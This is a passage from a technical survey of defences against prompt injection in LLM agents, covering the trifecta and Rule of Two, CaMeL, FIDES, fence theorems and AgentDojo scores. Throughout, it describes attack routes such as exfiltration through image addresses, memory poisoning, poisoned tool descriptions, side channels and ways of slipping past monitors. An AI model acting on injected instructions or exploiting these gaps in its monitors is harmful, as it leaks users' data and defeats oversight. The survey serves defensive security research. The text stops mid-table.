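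$$e \notin E(T \setminus \{t\}).$$

An invoice assistant that keeps a shell, a network connection and the bank credentials fails this test, so omitting its payment tool doesn't guarantee that it can't make payments. Checking tools one at a time won't reveal the problem, because $E(T)$ can be much larger than the union of what each tool does alone. For example, an agent with one tool that reads the supplier list and another that fetches web pages can publish the list by putting it into the address of a page it fetches, which neither tool can do alone.

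### What the remaining tools can do together

OpenAI tells companies to test for failures in which "approved capabilities combine into an unintended business effect". General-purpose interpreters, such as a shell or Python, are the extreme case, because a single entry on the tool list permits every program the interpreter can run. A list of three tools may therefore be no safer than a list of fifty. Restricting the interpreter to approved commands helps only if someone knows everything those commands do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack in which Claude Code asked for approval before running many network commands, but not before running a routine diagnostic command that leaked data when it looked up an address.

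Reading can also send information. To fetch a web page, an agent transmits an address, which the model may have written. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a possible way for information to leave, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link. An application requests an image from a server before displaying it, often without a click, so the chat window can send information even if no tool on the agent's list does.

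A database tool called "query" may also accept statements that change records. Whether those statements take effect depends on the permissions of the login the tool uses. As a precaution, L3M classes running SQL, the standard database language, on a remote cluster as irreversible, in the same tier as an unrestricted shell.

File writes are the easiest path to execution to miss. An agent that can't execute anything itself can still trigger execution by writing text to a folder, if another program later treats that text as a build script, a scheduled job or a batch of records to import.

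A single mail assistant can have several of these paths. Its developers call it read-only because it cannot send, move or delete mail. But it can search the mailbox, open messages, fetch web pages linked in them, query the supplier database and save summaries in a shared folder. Its answers appear in a chat window, and the harness logs every call.

| Output of the assistant | Possible effect | How to close the path |
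|---|---|---|
| Text in the chat window | A clerk pays, replies or forwards something because of it | No software limit does this; the clerk has to judge the text |
| An image in the answer | The window requests the image, and the address carries data out | Display plain text, or load images only from the company's servers |
| A link in the answer | The same, once the clerk clicks | Remove links, or allow only approved addresses |
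| A call to open a message | The server marks it as read and may send a receipt | Use a mail connection that changes nothing and sends no receipts |
| A web address to fetch | The address carries data out, or the visit itself confirms an order | Remove web access, or allow only a fixed list of safe addresses |
| A database query | The query changes a supplier's record | Use a database login that cannot write |
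| A summary in the shared folder | Another program imports it, or another agent follows it as an instruction | Use a folder that no other program or agent reads |
| The text of a call, kept in the log | A log viewer loads an image, or an alert starts an automated job | Display logs as plain text and trigger nothing from their contents |

Ordinary engineering closes most of these paths, but it usually makes the assistant less useful. For example, an assistant that cannot follow links will miss an invoice that a supplier has linked to. The path through the clerk stays open by design, since an assistant whose answers influence nobody has no purpose. Eisenach and colleagues concede that L3M leaves the same path open, because no token covers what the model writes to a person or whatever that person pastes elsewhere.

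The table also shows why human approval before sending isn't enough. OpenAI's guide considers an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval controls the reply, but it comes after the agent has read sensitive records and doesn't stop them from leaving by another permitted path. The guide suggests looking for the "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential thing the agent can cause before someone or something else makes an independent decision. For the mail assistant, that could be a leak of the whole mailbox. If the database login allows writing, it could be a new account number in the supplier register, which would redirect later payments.

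### Which ability to give up

Developers rarely have time to trace every path, so they use rules of thumb to decide which ability to leave out. The best known is Willison's lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. To steal data, an attacker needs something to steal, a way to give the agent instructions, and a way to get the data out, so removing any of the three abilities blocks the theft. The mail assistant has all three even though it has no tool for sending mail.

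The rule does not depend on detecting attacks. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of them, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. He aims his advice especially at people who combine tools from different vendors, because no single vendor can see the combination. When vendors have fixed this kind of vulnerability in their own products, they have usually done so by blocking the route by which data could leave.

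Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond theft. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta proposes that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally.

Property C includes actions such as payments, which Willison's version leaves out. Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. In the BC version, it processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. In the AC version, it has no sensitive data, perhaps because it runs in a test environment. In the AB version, it can send replies only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The company's paying assistant has all three properties, and the drafting assistant lacks C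 because it leaves payments to a clerk.

An agent may also change versions during a session. It could start as AC and search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A runtime monitor enforces this kind of fence. A malicious page may already have hijacked the agent by then, so the fence works only if it blocks every way to send data out, including images in the final answer. If a task needs all three properties at once, Meta requires supervision through human approval or another reliable check.

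Meta calls the resulting reduction in risk deterministic, which is fair when a developer removes a property outright. But its examples also count weaker measures as removal, such as accepting messages only from friends. A friend's account can be hijacked, and a friend can forward a stranger's message. Human approval may fail too, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An invoice assistant that reads only authenticated invoices satisfies the rule as BC but can still pay the wrong supplier.

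OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, defines excessive agency in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs cause damage. The definition applies whatever made the model malfunction, so it covers both mistakes and attacks. OWASP names three root causes, each with a different fix. An invoice assistant with a payment tool it never needs has excessive functionality, and the developer should remove the tool. If its database login can edit supplier records but it only needs to read them, it has excessive permissions and needs a weaker credential. If it makes large payments that nobody confirms, it has excessive autonomy and needs an approval step. The security company Akamai reports that the 2026 list moves the risk from sixth place to third.

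*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) distinguishes least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, from least agency, which limits what it may decide. A company that has worked hard on permissions can easily overlook least agency. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example met the first standard, because the agent reached only systems it was allowed to use, but not the second.

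### Dividing write and execute power in L3M

A coding agent can hardly work without both writing files and running programs, so L3M gives the two powers to different parties. The design borrows from a rule for computer memory, often written $W \oplus X$, under which a program can write to a region or execute it, but never both.

In L3M's version, a writer can edit files but cannot run them. A gate approves the exact contents by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. An executor runs only the approved contents, cannot alter them, and saves its results in a new directory. If the writer edits a file after approval, the hash no longer matches and the approval lapses.

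The simplest example is a Makefile, a file of commands for building a program. An agent may edit it, but only a person can approve it. The approval covers the Makefile, the files it directly includes and the scripts it calls, and L3M stores their fingerprint where no agent can write. The build takes no arguments from the model, so the model cannot use unexpected arguments to change what the approved commands do.

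For larger builds, L3M divides the work into stages. A fetch stage downloads dependencies over the network but has no access to the private source code. A build stage can read the source but has no network access. A run stage, which belongs to a different agent, executes the finished program without network access and can write only to a new output directory. If an instruction hijacks the building agent, that agent can produce a malicious program but has no authority to run it, and a hijacked running agent cannot change the program.

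This prevents an agent from executing code through files that another system later runs, as long as the gate and the sandbox work. Compiling a program can itself execute code, so the sandbox around the build stage has to work on its own. A person can also approve a harmful Makefile. Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks but state that they have no theorem about a whole session. A hijacked model can still do whatever its permissions allow. The trifecta is still possible, because L3M lets someone give one agent both private source code and access to any host on the internet.

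Eisenach and colleagues also measured what an agent loses without a shell. They ran the same model on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each. L3M, their harness, solved 41.7% with a shell and no review. With only tools whose effects the harness could undo or whose reach a token had limited in advance, it solved 27.0%, about two thirds as many. Claude Code, with its permission checks switched off, solved 59.5%, a lead the researchers attribute to L3M being untuned. With only 37 tasks, these figures are rough, but the drop may explain why developers are reluctant to remove the shell.

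### What harness developers build

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) examined 70 publicly available agent projects, nearly all open source, from a list fixed in March 2026. In 17%, tools ran directly on the host machine with no isolation. Another 45% used a separate process, which Hu describes as partial separation. Containers, which restrict the files and network a program can see, appeared in 31%, and the remaining 7% used WebAssembly, a format that lets a program do only what its host explicitly permits. So in 62% of the projects, the boundary was no stronger than a separate process, and any firm limit on execution had to come from the tool list, a monitor or the credentials.

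Hu found that every project with container isolation also had a policy engine, which is code that decides which actions to allow, compared with 23% of the projects without containers. Most projects without containers were therefore not using a policy engine to compensate. Hu's explanation is that developers who give agents more power to execute things also have to do more to govern them. Another possibility is that some teams care more about security and build both. The survey only shows which features occur together, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also records whether a project has a policy engine, but not whether the engine's rules are good.

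Either way, projects that lack one layer of protection tend to lack the others meant to back it up. Hu also found no explicit record of security events in 40% of the projects, and only 5% kept a log designed to reveal tampering. If an agent in one of those 40% had found another way to execute something, its owner would have no security log to check.

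## Separating planning from action: the designs and what has been proved

A company that wants an assistant to pay its invoices has to give it a payment tool, but can fix the steps the assistant will follow before it reads anything an outsider wrote. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to limit what untrusted text can do to an agent, most of them built on this idea. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on the current kind of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so every pattern limits which tasks the agent can take on. In return, text from an outsider should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

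### Six patterns and what an injection can still do

The action selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the result. A customer-service bot, for example, might choose between fetching a link to the customer's last order and opening the password settings. Instructions hidden in a file or database cannot reach the model, because it reads neither. If an attacker persuades a customer to paste in a malicious prompt, the bot may choose the wrong action, but only from the list. But developers have to foresee every useful action when they write the list.

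In the more permissive plan-then-execute design, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data, and the result of one call may feed the next. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing John Doe. Hidden instructions in a calendar invitation cannot add a third call or change the recipient, but they can rewrite the body of the email. An injection can do more when the plan leaves more undecided. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider a file-organising assistant that commits only to using the commands `find` and `mv`, which search for and move files. A malicious file could still make it find sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

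The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which has no tools and can return only an answer too small to contain an instruction, such as "yes" or "no". Ordinary code or another model then uses the answers. For example, an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department could ask whether each file is an invoice. An attacker who plants a malicious file can at most get that file counted as an invoice, which they could also do by writing a real one. The pattern therefore helps prevent file leaks but gives a company less protection against attackers who send invoices.

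In the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model makes the plan and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The quarantined model's answer is stored in a variable, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. Ordinary software fills in the value when the tool is called. An injection in the untrusted text never reaches the privileged model, but it can control what the variable contains.

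Code-then-execute takes this further by having the privileged model write a whole program that can call tools and quarantined models. The program for John Doe's schedule would read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the entries, and then send him the result. A malicious calendar entry can still change the text he receives.

Context minimisation defends against attacks in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's bot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the software deletes the customer's words, including the discount instruction, before the model writes the quote from the results. The customer can still influence the query.

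Developers can easily undo these protections while trying to make an agent more useful. For an agent that answers questions from a database, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that only generated code should process the rows, so that no model reads them. The agent then can't read its results to judge whether they answer the question. If a developer restores that ability, text in the rows can influence the model again.

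### CaMeL and the document for Bob

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, is the main example of code-then-execute. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with its developers' own example. A user writes "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting" and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

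```
notes    = find_recent_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The quarantined model answers the two questions. It has no tools, so a malicious line in the notes cannot make it fetch or send anything.

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023, and CaMeL's developers used this example to show a flaw in it. If someone who can edit the notes replaces Bob's address with their own, the quarantined model returns the new address and the program sends the document to the attacker, even though every step of the plan is unchanged.

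CaMeL runs the program in a custom interpreter that attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so `address`, which came from `notes`, counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which might always allow the program to read the notes but allow it to email only trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the email goes out; otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user to approve the message.

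An attacker could also leave the address alone and change the name of the document, say to a spreadsheet of salaries. A policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the file would stop the email if Bob is not. If he is, he receives the wrong document, because the tags record where a value came from but not whether it is correct.

The design does not rely on a model recognising attacks, so a quarantined model that follows every injected instruction still cannot make a call the policy forbids. The protection does depend on well-written policies, however. Willison quotes the developers as saying that prompt injection is "not fully solved", partly because users have to write and maintain policies, and partly because frequent approval requests tire people. The design also helps protect privacy, because the privileged model never sees the notes. A company could rent a powerful model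 for planning and run a smaller one on its own machines to read private data.

### FIDES and the labelled context

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any part of the system reads the notes. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time and controls what data it receives as it proceeds. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats both systems as versions of the dual-LLM pattern because both keep untrusted data out of the planner's context.

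In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give every piece of data a label showing whether it is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from two sources is trusted only if both sources are, and only people who may read both sources may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of the two.

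The software checks these labels before each tool call. Under one policy, it allows a call with serious consequences only if the decision to make the call, and every argument in it, carries a trusted label. Under another, it lets an argument $a$ go out to a set of recipients $R$ only if

$$R \subseteq \mathrm{readers}(a).$$

The rule about readers does not stop an injection from hijacking the agent, but it limits what the hijacked agent can disclose.

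These rules severely restrict an ordinary agent. Nobody can trace exactly which part of a model's context influenced its output, so the software has to assume that all of it did. After a single untrusted email enters the context, everything the model produces counts as untrusted, and the agent can no longer make any consequential tool call.

FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. When a tool result would make the context less trusted, the software stores that result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted fields stay visible. To forward three emails to a colleague, the planner reads the mailbox and then passes the variable to the messaging tool. The decision to send depends only on the user's request, even though the message contains untrusted text. A developer can therefore require the recipient to be trusted without requiring the same of the message.

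For some tasks, the planner needs information about the hidden text. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request among three emails, the planner queries a quarantined model about whether there is one, and the software forces the answer to be yes or no. FIDES includes the answer's type in its label because a yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, while free text can carry instructions. A developer may then write a policy that accepts one untrusted bit as grounds for creating a calendar entry. This means accepting that whoever sends the email controls both that bit and the details of the meeting, which the planner obtains with a second query.

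The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. In one test by Costa and colleagues, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid an untrusted description from the planner but showed it the amounts, which were labelled trusted. The planner classified a large amount as suspicious and changed the password, which no policy prohibited. If outsiders can influence the amounts, however, both the trusted label and the decision to change the password are wrong.

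Costa and colleagues prove that their method of tracking labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Consider one path that the agent may take through its task, and let $g$ be the effect of that path on stored data. If two sets of data $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree on everything public, their results must too:

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2).$$

Therefore, no step on the path can copy a secret to a place outsiders can see. The property does not cover what an outsider could infer from which path the agent took.

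### What separation does not protect

As the fraudster's invoice showed, a fixed plan protects the choice of steps but not the values passed between them. A changed value can also be hard to see. In the email assistant that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse, an instruction hidden in an attacker's email could make the assistant search for sensitive information and encode it in its reply as invisible characters. Even a careful user who reviewed the reply might miss them.

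Separation also protects less when the component that carries out the plan is an agent. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes designs in which a planner sets the broad steps and a second agent decides how to do each one. An injection can take over that second agent for the length of a step. The paper therefore recommends giving it only the tool it needs at that moment, so that an agent adding up costs cannot send email. This protects less at the email step, when the agent has the email tool and may be working from malicious text.

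Some tasks cannot have a fixed plan at all. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. If $S(d)$ is the set of sequences that complete the task for data $d$, this means

$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

Forwarding three emails meets the condition, because the agent can pass along their contents without reading them. Doing whatever is due today in a to-do app fails it, because the list could contain anything, and a planner can only prepare for a few foreseeable cases, using yes-or-no questions or a menu of options. In the banking tasks that Costa and colleagues tested, users often asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES was right to block most of the resulting actions, because instructions in an untrusted file look the same as an injection.

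Del Rosario and colleagues recommend letting the agent make a new plan when a step fails. But a planner that reads a website's error message is reading text written by the website's owner, and an attacker could deliberately cause an error and put instructions in the message. To keep the protection, the software would have to tell the planner only which step failed, or choose from a fixed list of errors.

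Information can also escape through side channels, without appearing in any value, so a check on the contents of each call will not catch it. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) describe a program that contacts a server as many times as a secret number indicates. No request carries private data, but anyone who reads the server's log can learn the number by counting the requests. A program that stops with an error only when a secret meets some condition reveals one bit each time it runs, and the time a program takes can also reveal information.

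The approach assumes that the planner has read nothing untrusted. CaMeL treats the user's request as safe, but Tallam and Miller object that a phishing message could persuade a user to paste in a malicious prompt. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a reported attack in which a malicious server offered a tool with hidden instructions in its description, and the agent loaded that description at the start of the session. OpenDev's Planner has a similar weakness because it reads the user's code before it writes a plan.

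### Why noninterference asks too much

Explicit secrecy leaves out the path the agent takes. Noninterference, an older and stricter standard in computer security, includes it. Write $\mathrm{Act}(r)$ for everything an attacker sends during a run $r$, and $\mathrm{Obs}(r)$ for everything the attacker sees. Noninterference requires that for any two runs, whatever secrets they contain,

$$\mathrm{Act}(r_1) = \mathrm{Act}(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Obs}(r_1) = \mathrm{Obs}(r_2).$$

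An attacker who sends the same emails must therefore see the same results, whether the company's balance is €100 or €1 million.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proves a version of noninterference for the whole language, including agents that write and run code. This version ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. A computer has checked the proof. The interpreter that the proof covers is also the harness that calls the model, so the gap between the proof and the installed software is smaller than usual.

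Useful agents violate noninterference by design. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. Anyone who writes to it learns something private, which the user intended but noninterference forbids. Costa and colleagues similarly conclude that enforcing noninterference would come close to banning every tool call with publicly visible effects after the agent had read anything secret.

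Developers could instead write down exceptions, a practice known as declassification, but someone then has to write a release policy for each task. Such a policy also describes what an agent may disclose, whereas the company wants to know what else a prompt injection could make it disclose.

### Relative security

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares an agent with a hypothetical reference agent. Both run the same plan, start with the same memory and trusted inputs, and are subject to the same runtime monitor. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted content. The definition treats whatever the reference agent discloses as part of the task and counts only additional disclosures against the real agent.

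A leak is a failure of noninterference. Two runs with secrets $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ leak if the attacker sends the same things in both and sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every pair of secrets,

$$\text{the agent leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reference leaks } (\sigma_1, \sigma_2).$$

The calendar assistant satisfies the definition because the attacker may use a different email against the reference agent. Suppose an email that isn't a meeting request says "send your calendar", and the assistant complies. The attacker could have learned the same free times with a genuine request, so the attacker gains nothing from the injection. But if the assistant also holds a password reset code and an email gets it to send the code, it fails the definition, because no email would have obtained that code from the reference agent.

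The freedom to choose another email can make the definition miss an attack. Suppose an agent tells a caller whether a guessed PIN is right, and an injection makes it send the PIN itself. Under the definition, this is not a new leak, because for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart. In practice, the attacker now needs one email instead of thousands of guesses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* therefore also defines a stricter, uniform version, which the PIN agent fails. In this version, the reference agent's inputs can depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secrets.

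Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified every result in the paper. Claude Code helped generate the proofs, which run to about 31,600 lines together with the definitions. Readers don't have to trust Claude's reasoning, because Isabelle checks each step, but the definitions may still not describe real agents.

### The fence theorem

The simplest agent in the paper summarises an email for Alice. Its plan is to look up her private account number, read the email and show her a summary, but it also has a tool for fetching web pages. An attacker's email tells it to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the account number in the address. If the model complies, the attacker can read the number in the server's log. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this summariser is not relatively secure.

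The fenced summariser follows the same plan, but its monitor withdraws the fetching tool when the agent reads the email. If the model still requests the page, the monitor blocks the request. The attacker sees nothing, and Alice gets her summary.

The fence theorem extends this result to every possible plan, and to every way in which a model might mistake text for instructions. It holds under these conditions:

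- The monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call, as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content.
- No later input gives any of those tools back.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a program of several steps.
- The model follows injected instructions at moments fixed in advance. It does not choose the moment by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the calls that reach them, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.
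- The run eventually ends.

The proof compares the real agent and the reference agent step by step. An injected call can only come after the agent has read untrusted content, and by then the monitor has withdrawn the tool and refuses the call. The refusal changes nothing the attacker can see, so the reference agent can wait during that step. Every other step is the same in both agents. The argument matches each run with one reference run on the same inputs, so it also proves the stricter, uniform version of relative security.

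An agent that processes mail all day never finishes its run and eventually needs its tools back. The theorem extends to such an agent if the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever and the monitor returns the tools only after a fresh session has cleared the model's context. In one of the paper's examples, the monitor returns the sending tool too early, when a new report arrives. Yesterday's malicious email is still in the context, and the model sends the report to the attacker.

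An injection that amounts to a whole program can defeat a fence without calling any tool. For example, a plan might read a secret and an email, then send the email back to its author. If the injected program overwrites the stored email with the secret, the plan's last step sends the secret to the email's author. A fence is enough only if the software discards everything the injected program writes and the monitor blocks the program's reads as well as its tool calls.

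A company that wants to rely on the theorem also has to make sure its software fits the mathematical description. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* lists seven assumptions about the deployment.

| Assumption | What has to hold | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or alter steps | The model makes the planned calls itself |
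| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent also has a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Mediated reads | Content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | The harness loads new mail into the prompt before it tells the monitor |
| Silent denials | The attacker cannot notice a refused call | A refusal appears in an error message or a public log |
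| Limited observation | The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | Showing the answer to the user loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session removes everything the model kept from untrusted content | The agent has a long-term memory |
| Trusted channels | The attacker cannot write to the sources of trusted inputs | A calendar counts as trusted but accepts invitations from strangers |

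The paper models a reported attack on ChatGPT to show how one of these assumptions can fail. A malicious page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose address contained the user's messages. Starting a new conversation cleared the context, but ChatGPT then reloaded the instruction from memory. The fence theorem applies again if the monitor treats the memory as untrusted content and withdraws the tools whenever the agent loads it.

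### Where to put the fence

The plan can also include its own fence, a call to a lock that disables the sending tool for the rest of the run. With a late fence, the agent reads an untrusted email and then a secret before it calls the lock, so an injection can make it send the secret just before the lock takes effect.

Locking after the agent reads the email but before it looks up the secret does not prevent every leak. The agent may already hold private data from an earlier session, and an injection in the email can cause it to send that data before the lock. Only the early fence, which locks before the agent reads any untrusted content, is secure for every model behaviour in which an injection triggers a single call.

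The early fence also restricts agents the most. A summariser loses nothing, because its plan never sends anything. But the invoice assistant has to read an email before it knows what to pay, and by then it would have lost the payment tool. Under the theorem, a plan can still use a tool that the model cannot call, so the harness could reserve payments for the plan's steps. That would prevent extra payments, but a fraudulent invoice could still supply the account number.

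### Approving a tool or approving a call

Human approval lets an agent use a tool after it has read untrusted content, and the proofs show that exactly what the person approves matters. In the paper's example, the agent repeatedly reads an email, receives a reply Alice has approved, and sends that reply.

Under tool approval, Alice's consent permits the next use of the sending tool, whatever message it sends. An attacker's email tells the agent to send Alice's private data. If the model complies after Alice has approved her reply but before the plan sends it, the monitor lets the data out because there is a valid approval. Sending the data also uses up that approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's own reply.

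Under call approval, Alice consents to one exact message. The monitor blocks the attempt to send private data because it doesn't match the message she approved, and her reply still goes out. The proof shows that the agent sends exactly the replies Alice approved for every model behaviour in which injections use only the sending tool and the model does not follow them forever.

An attacker who can measure timing can still learn a small amount about the private data. If the data is identical to the reply, the monitor allows the injected call and the message leaves one step early, so the attacker can infer that the two are equal. For most companies, this leak matters far less than whether they approve "a payment" or "€1,900 to this account".

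A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness as tool approval. If the monitor allows one message per run, an injection can make the agent send the attacker's message before the planned one. The limit works when the agent sends its one planned message before reading anything untrusted.

The proof treats Alice's approval as a trusted input. In the drafting assistant, the clerk approves an amount and an account that the model copied from an email. Call approval guarantees that the bank receives exactly what the clerk saw, but it does not protect against the clerk approving a fraudster's account.

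### What the proofs find in tagged designs

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* says that CaMeL's developers argued for its security from its design but did not prove it. The paper tests simplified versions of such systems. In one test, the agent plans to read Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, have a quarantined model write a reply using both, and send the reply to the attacker. Without tags, an injection in the email can make the quarantined model quote the notes in the reply, which leaks them to the attacker.

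With tags like CaMeL's, the reply counts as private because part of its input was private, so the monitor blocks it. This is secure whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker cannot see the blocked message. But the monitor also blocks legitimate replies, so the agent can no longer do its job. A better plan would give the quarantined model the notes only when the reply needs them.

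Tags can also miss a leak. Suppose the quarantined model reads the notes and the email, and the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on its answer. Both digits are public constants, so they pass every check. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker can then learn something about them from the digit. This agent satisfies explicit secrecy but not relative security. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. The paper leaves the analysis of that mode to future work.

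A list of approved web addresses can leak in a similar way. An injection could tell the agent to fetch an approved newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. The monitor permits the first request and blocks the second, so an attacker who sees whether the newsletter request went out learns whether the secret is 0. The proofs account for this leak only when the attacker can observe the timing of steps. For the weaker attacker in the fence theorem, only runs in which the same number of calls get through are compared, which excludes this leak.

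### Outside the theorem

Relative security concerns leaks, but the company mainly fears a wrong payment. If an email makes the agent pay a fraudster and the payment reveals nothing secret, the payment doesn't violate the definition. A fence around the payment tool would still block it, because the monitor refuses every call to a withdrawn tool. This is an ordinary safety property of the monitor and doesn't depend on the theorem.

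The paper also leaves out side channels, systems of several agents and mistakes by the planner. If the planner misunderstands the clerk and writes a plan that emails the supplier list to everyone, the reference agent does the same, so the real agent counts as secure. The theorem also excludes tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine run by an attacker who sees each query before choosing a reply. Finally, the theorem does not apply to agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, such as the ordinary paying assistant. These agents have no plan made before the first untrusted read, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

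Because the definition compares two agents, taking away a tool can turn a secure agent into an insecure one. Taking away a tool never makes an agent violate one of Schneider's safety properties that it satisfied before. Suppose a plan sends a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection also sends it by fetching a web page. The injection discloses nothing extra, so the agent is relatively secure. If the developer removes the sending tool but leaves the fetching tool, the reference agent stops disclosing the secret while the injection still sends it. The agent then fails the test even though it discloses less than before.

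Relative security shares a weakness with safety properties, because a monitor that refuses every call satisfies both. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls such a monitor "trivially relatively secure" and warns that developers have to check separately whether the agent can still complete its tasks.

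## Benchmark tests of constrained agents

The proofs don't show how much work a constrained agent can still finish, so a useful test has to measure completed tasks as well as successful attacks. FIDES and CaMeL have scores for both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tools. A newer study starts after the model has produced a dangerous command and measures how often the surrounding software stops it.

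### How AgentDojo scores an agent

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack account for team messages, a travel agency and an online bank. They wrote 97 tasks that a user might set and 27 goals that an attacker might have. In the bank, for example, one user wants the agent to pay a bill stored in a text file, and one attacker wants it to send him as much money as possible. Pairing each user task with each attacker goal in the same environment gives

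$$40\cdot 6 + 21\cdot 5 + 20\cdot 7 + 16\cdot 9 = 629$$

security cases. In each case, the attacker's instruction sits in data that the agent needs to read for the user's task.

Ordinary code then compares the environment before and after the run and produces three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
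- Attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the attacker gets what he wants.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to security. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked. One attack required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. It never succeeded, often because the model completed only one of the two steps.

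The original tests included a tool filter, a simple defence related to plan-action separation. Before it reads any data, the model chooses the tools that the task needs and loses access to the rest. Without defences, an attack that addressed the user and the model by name succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. With the filter, attacks succeeded in 7.5%. The filter cannot help when the user's task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of cases. The invoice company's paying assistant has this problem because it needs the payment tool to pay genuine bills.

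### FIDES in 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o. FIDES hides untrusted data from the planner and checks labels before each tool call. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without policy enforcement, and none on FIDES with it. The 21 succeeded because the planner could still reveal a hidden email and then follow the instructions in it.

These counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had misjudged. In some, the benchmark recorded a successful attack even though the monitor had blocked the call. In others, the attack only changed some text or caused a Slack message that the policy allowed. The zero therefore means that no attack got past the policies, though an attacker could still have influenced what the user read.

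The zero also depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. They wanted a clear baseline, and this is a reasonable way to test the enforcement, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will use.

The price was a large drop in completed tasks, even when nobody attacked.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies | Share of tasks whose steps depend on the data |
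|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
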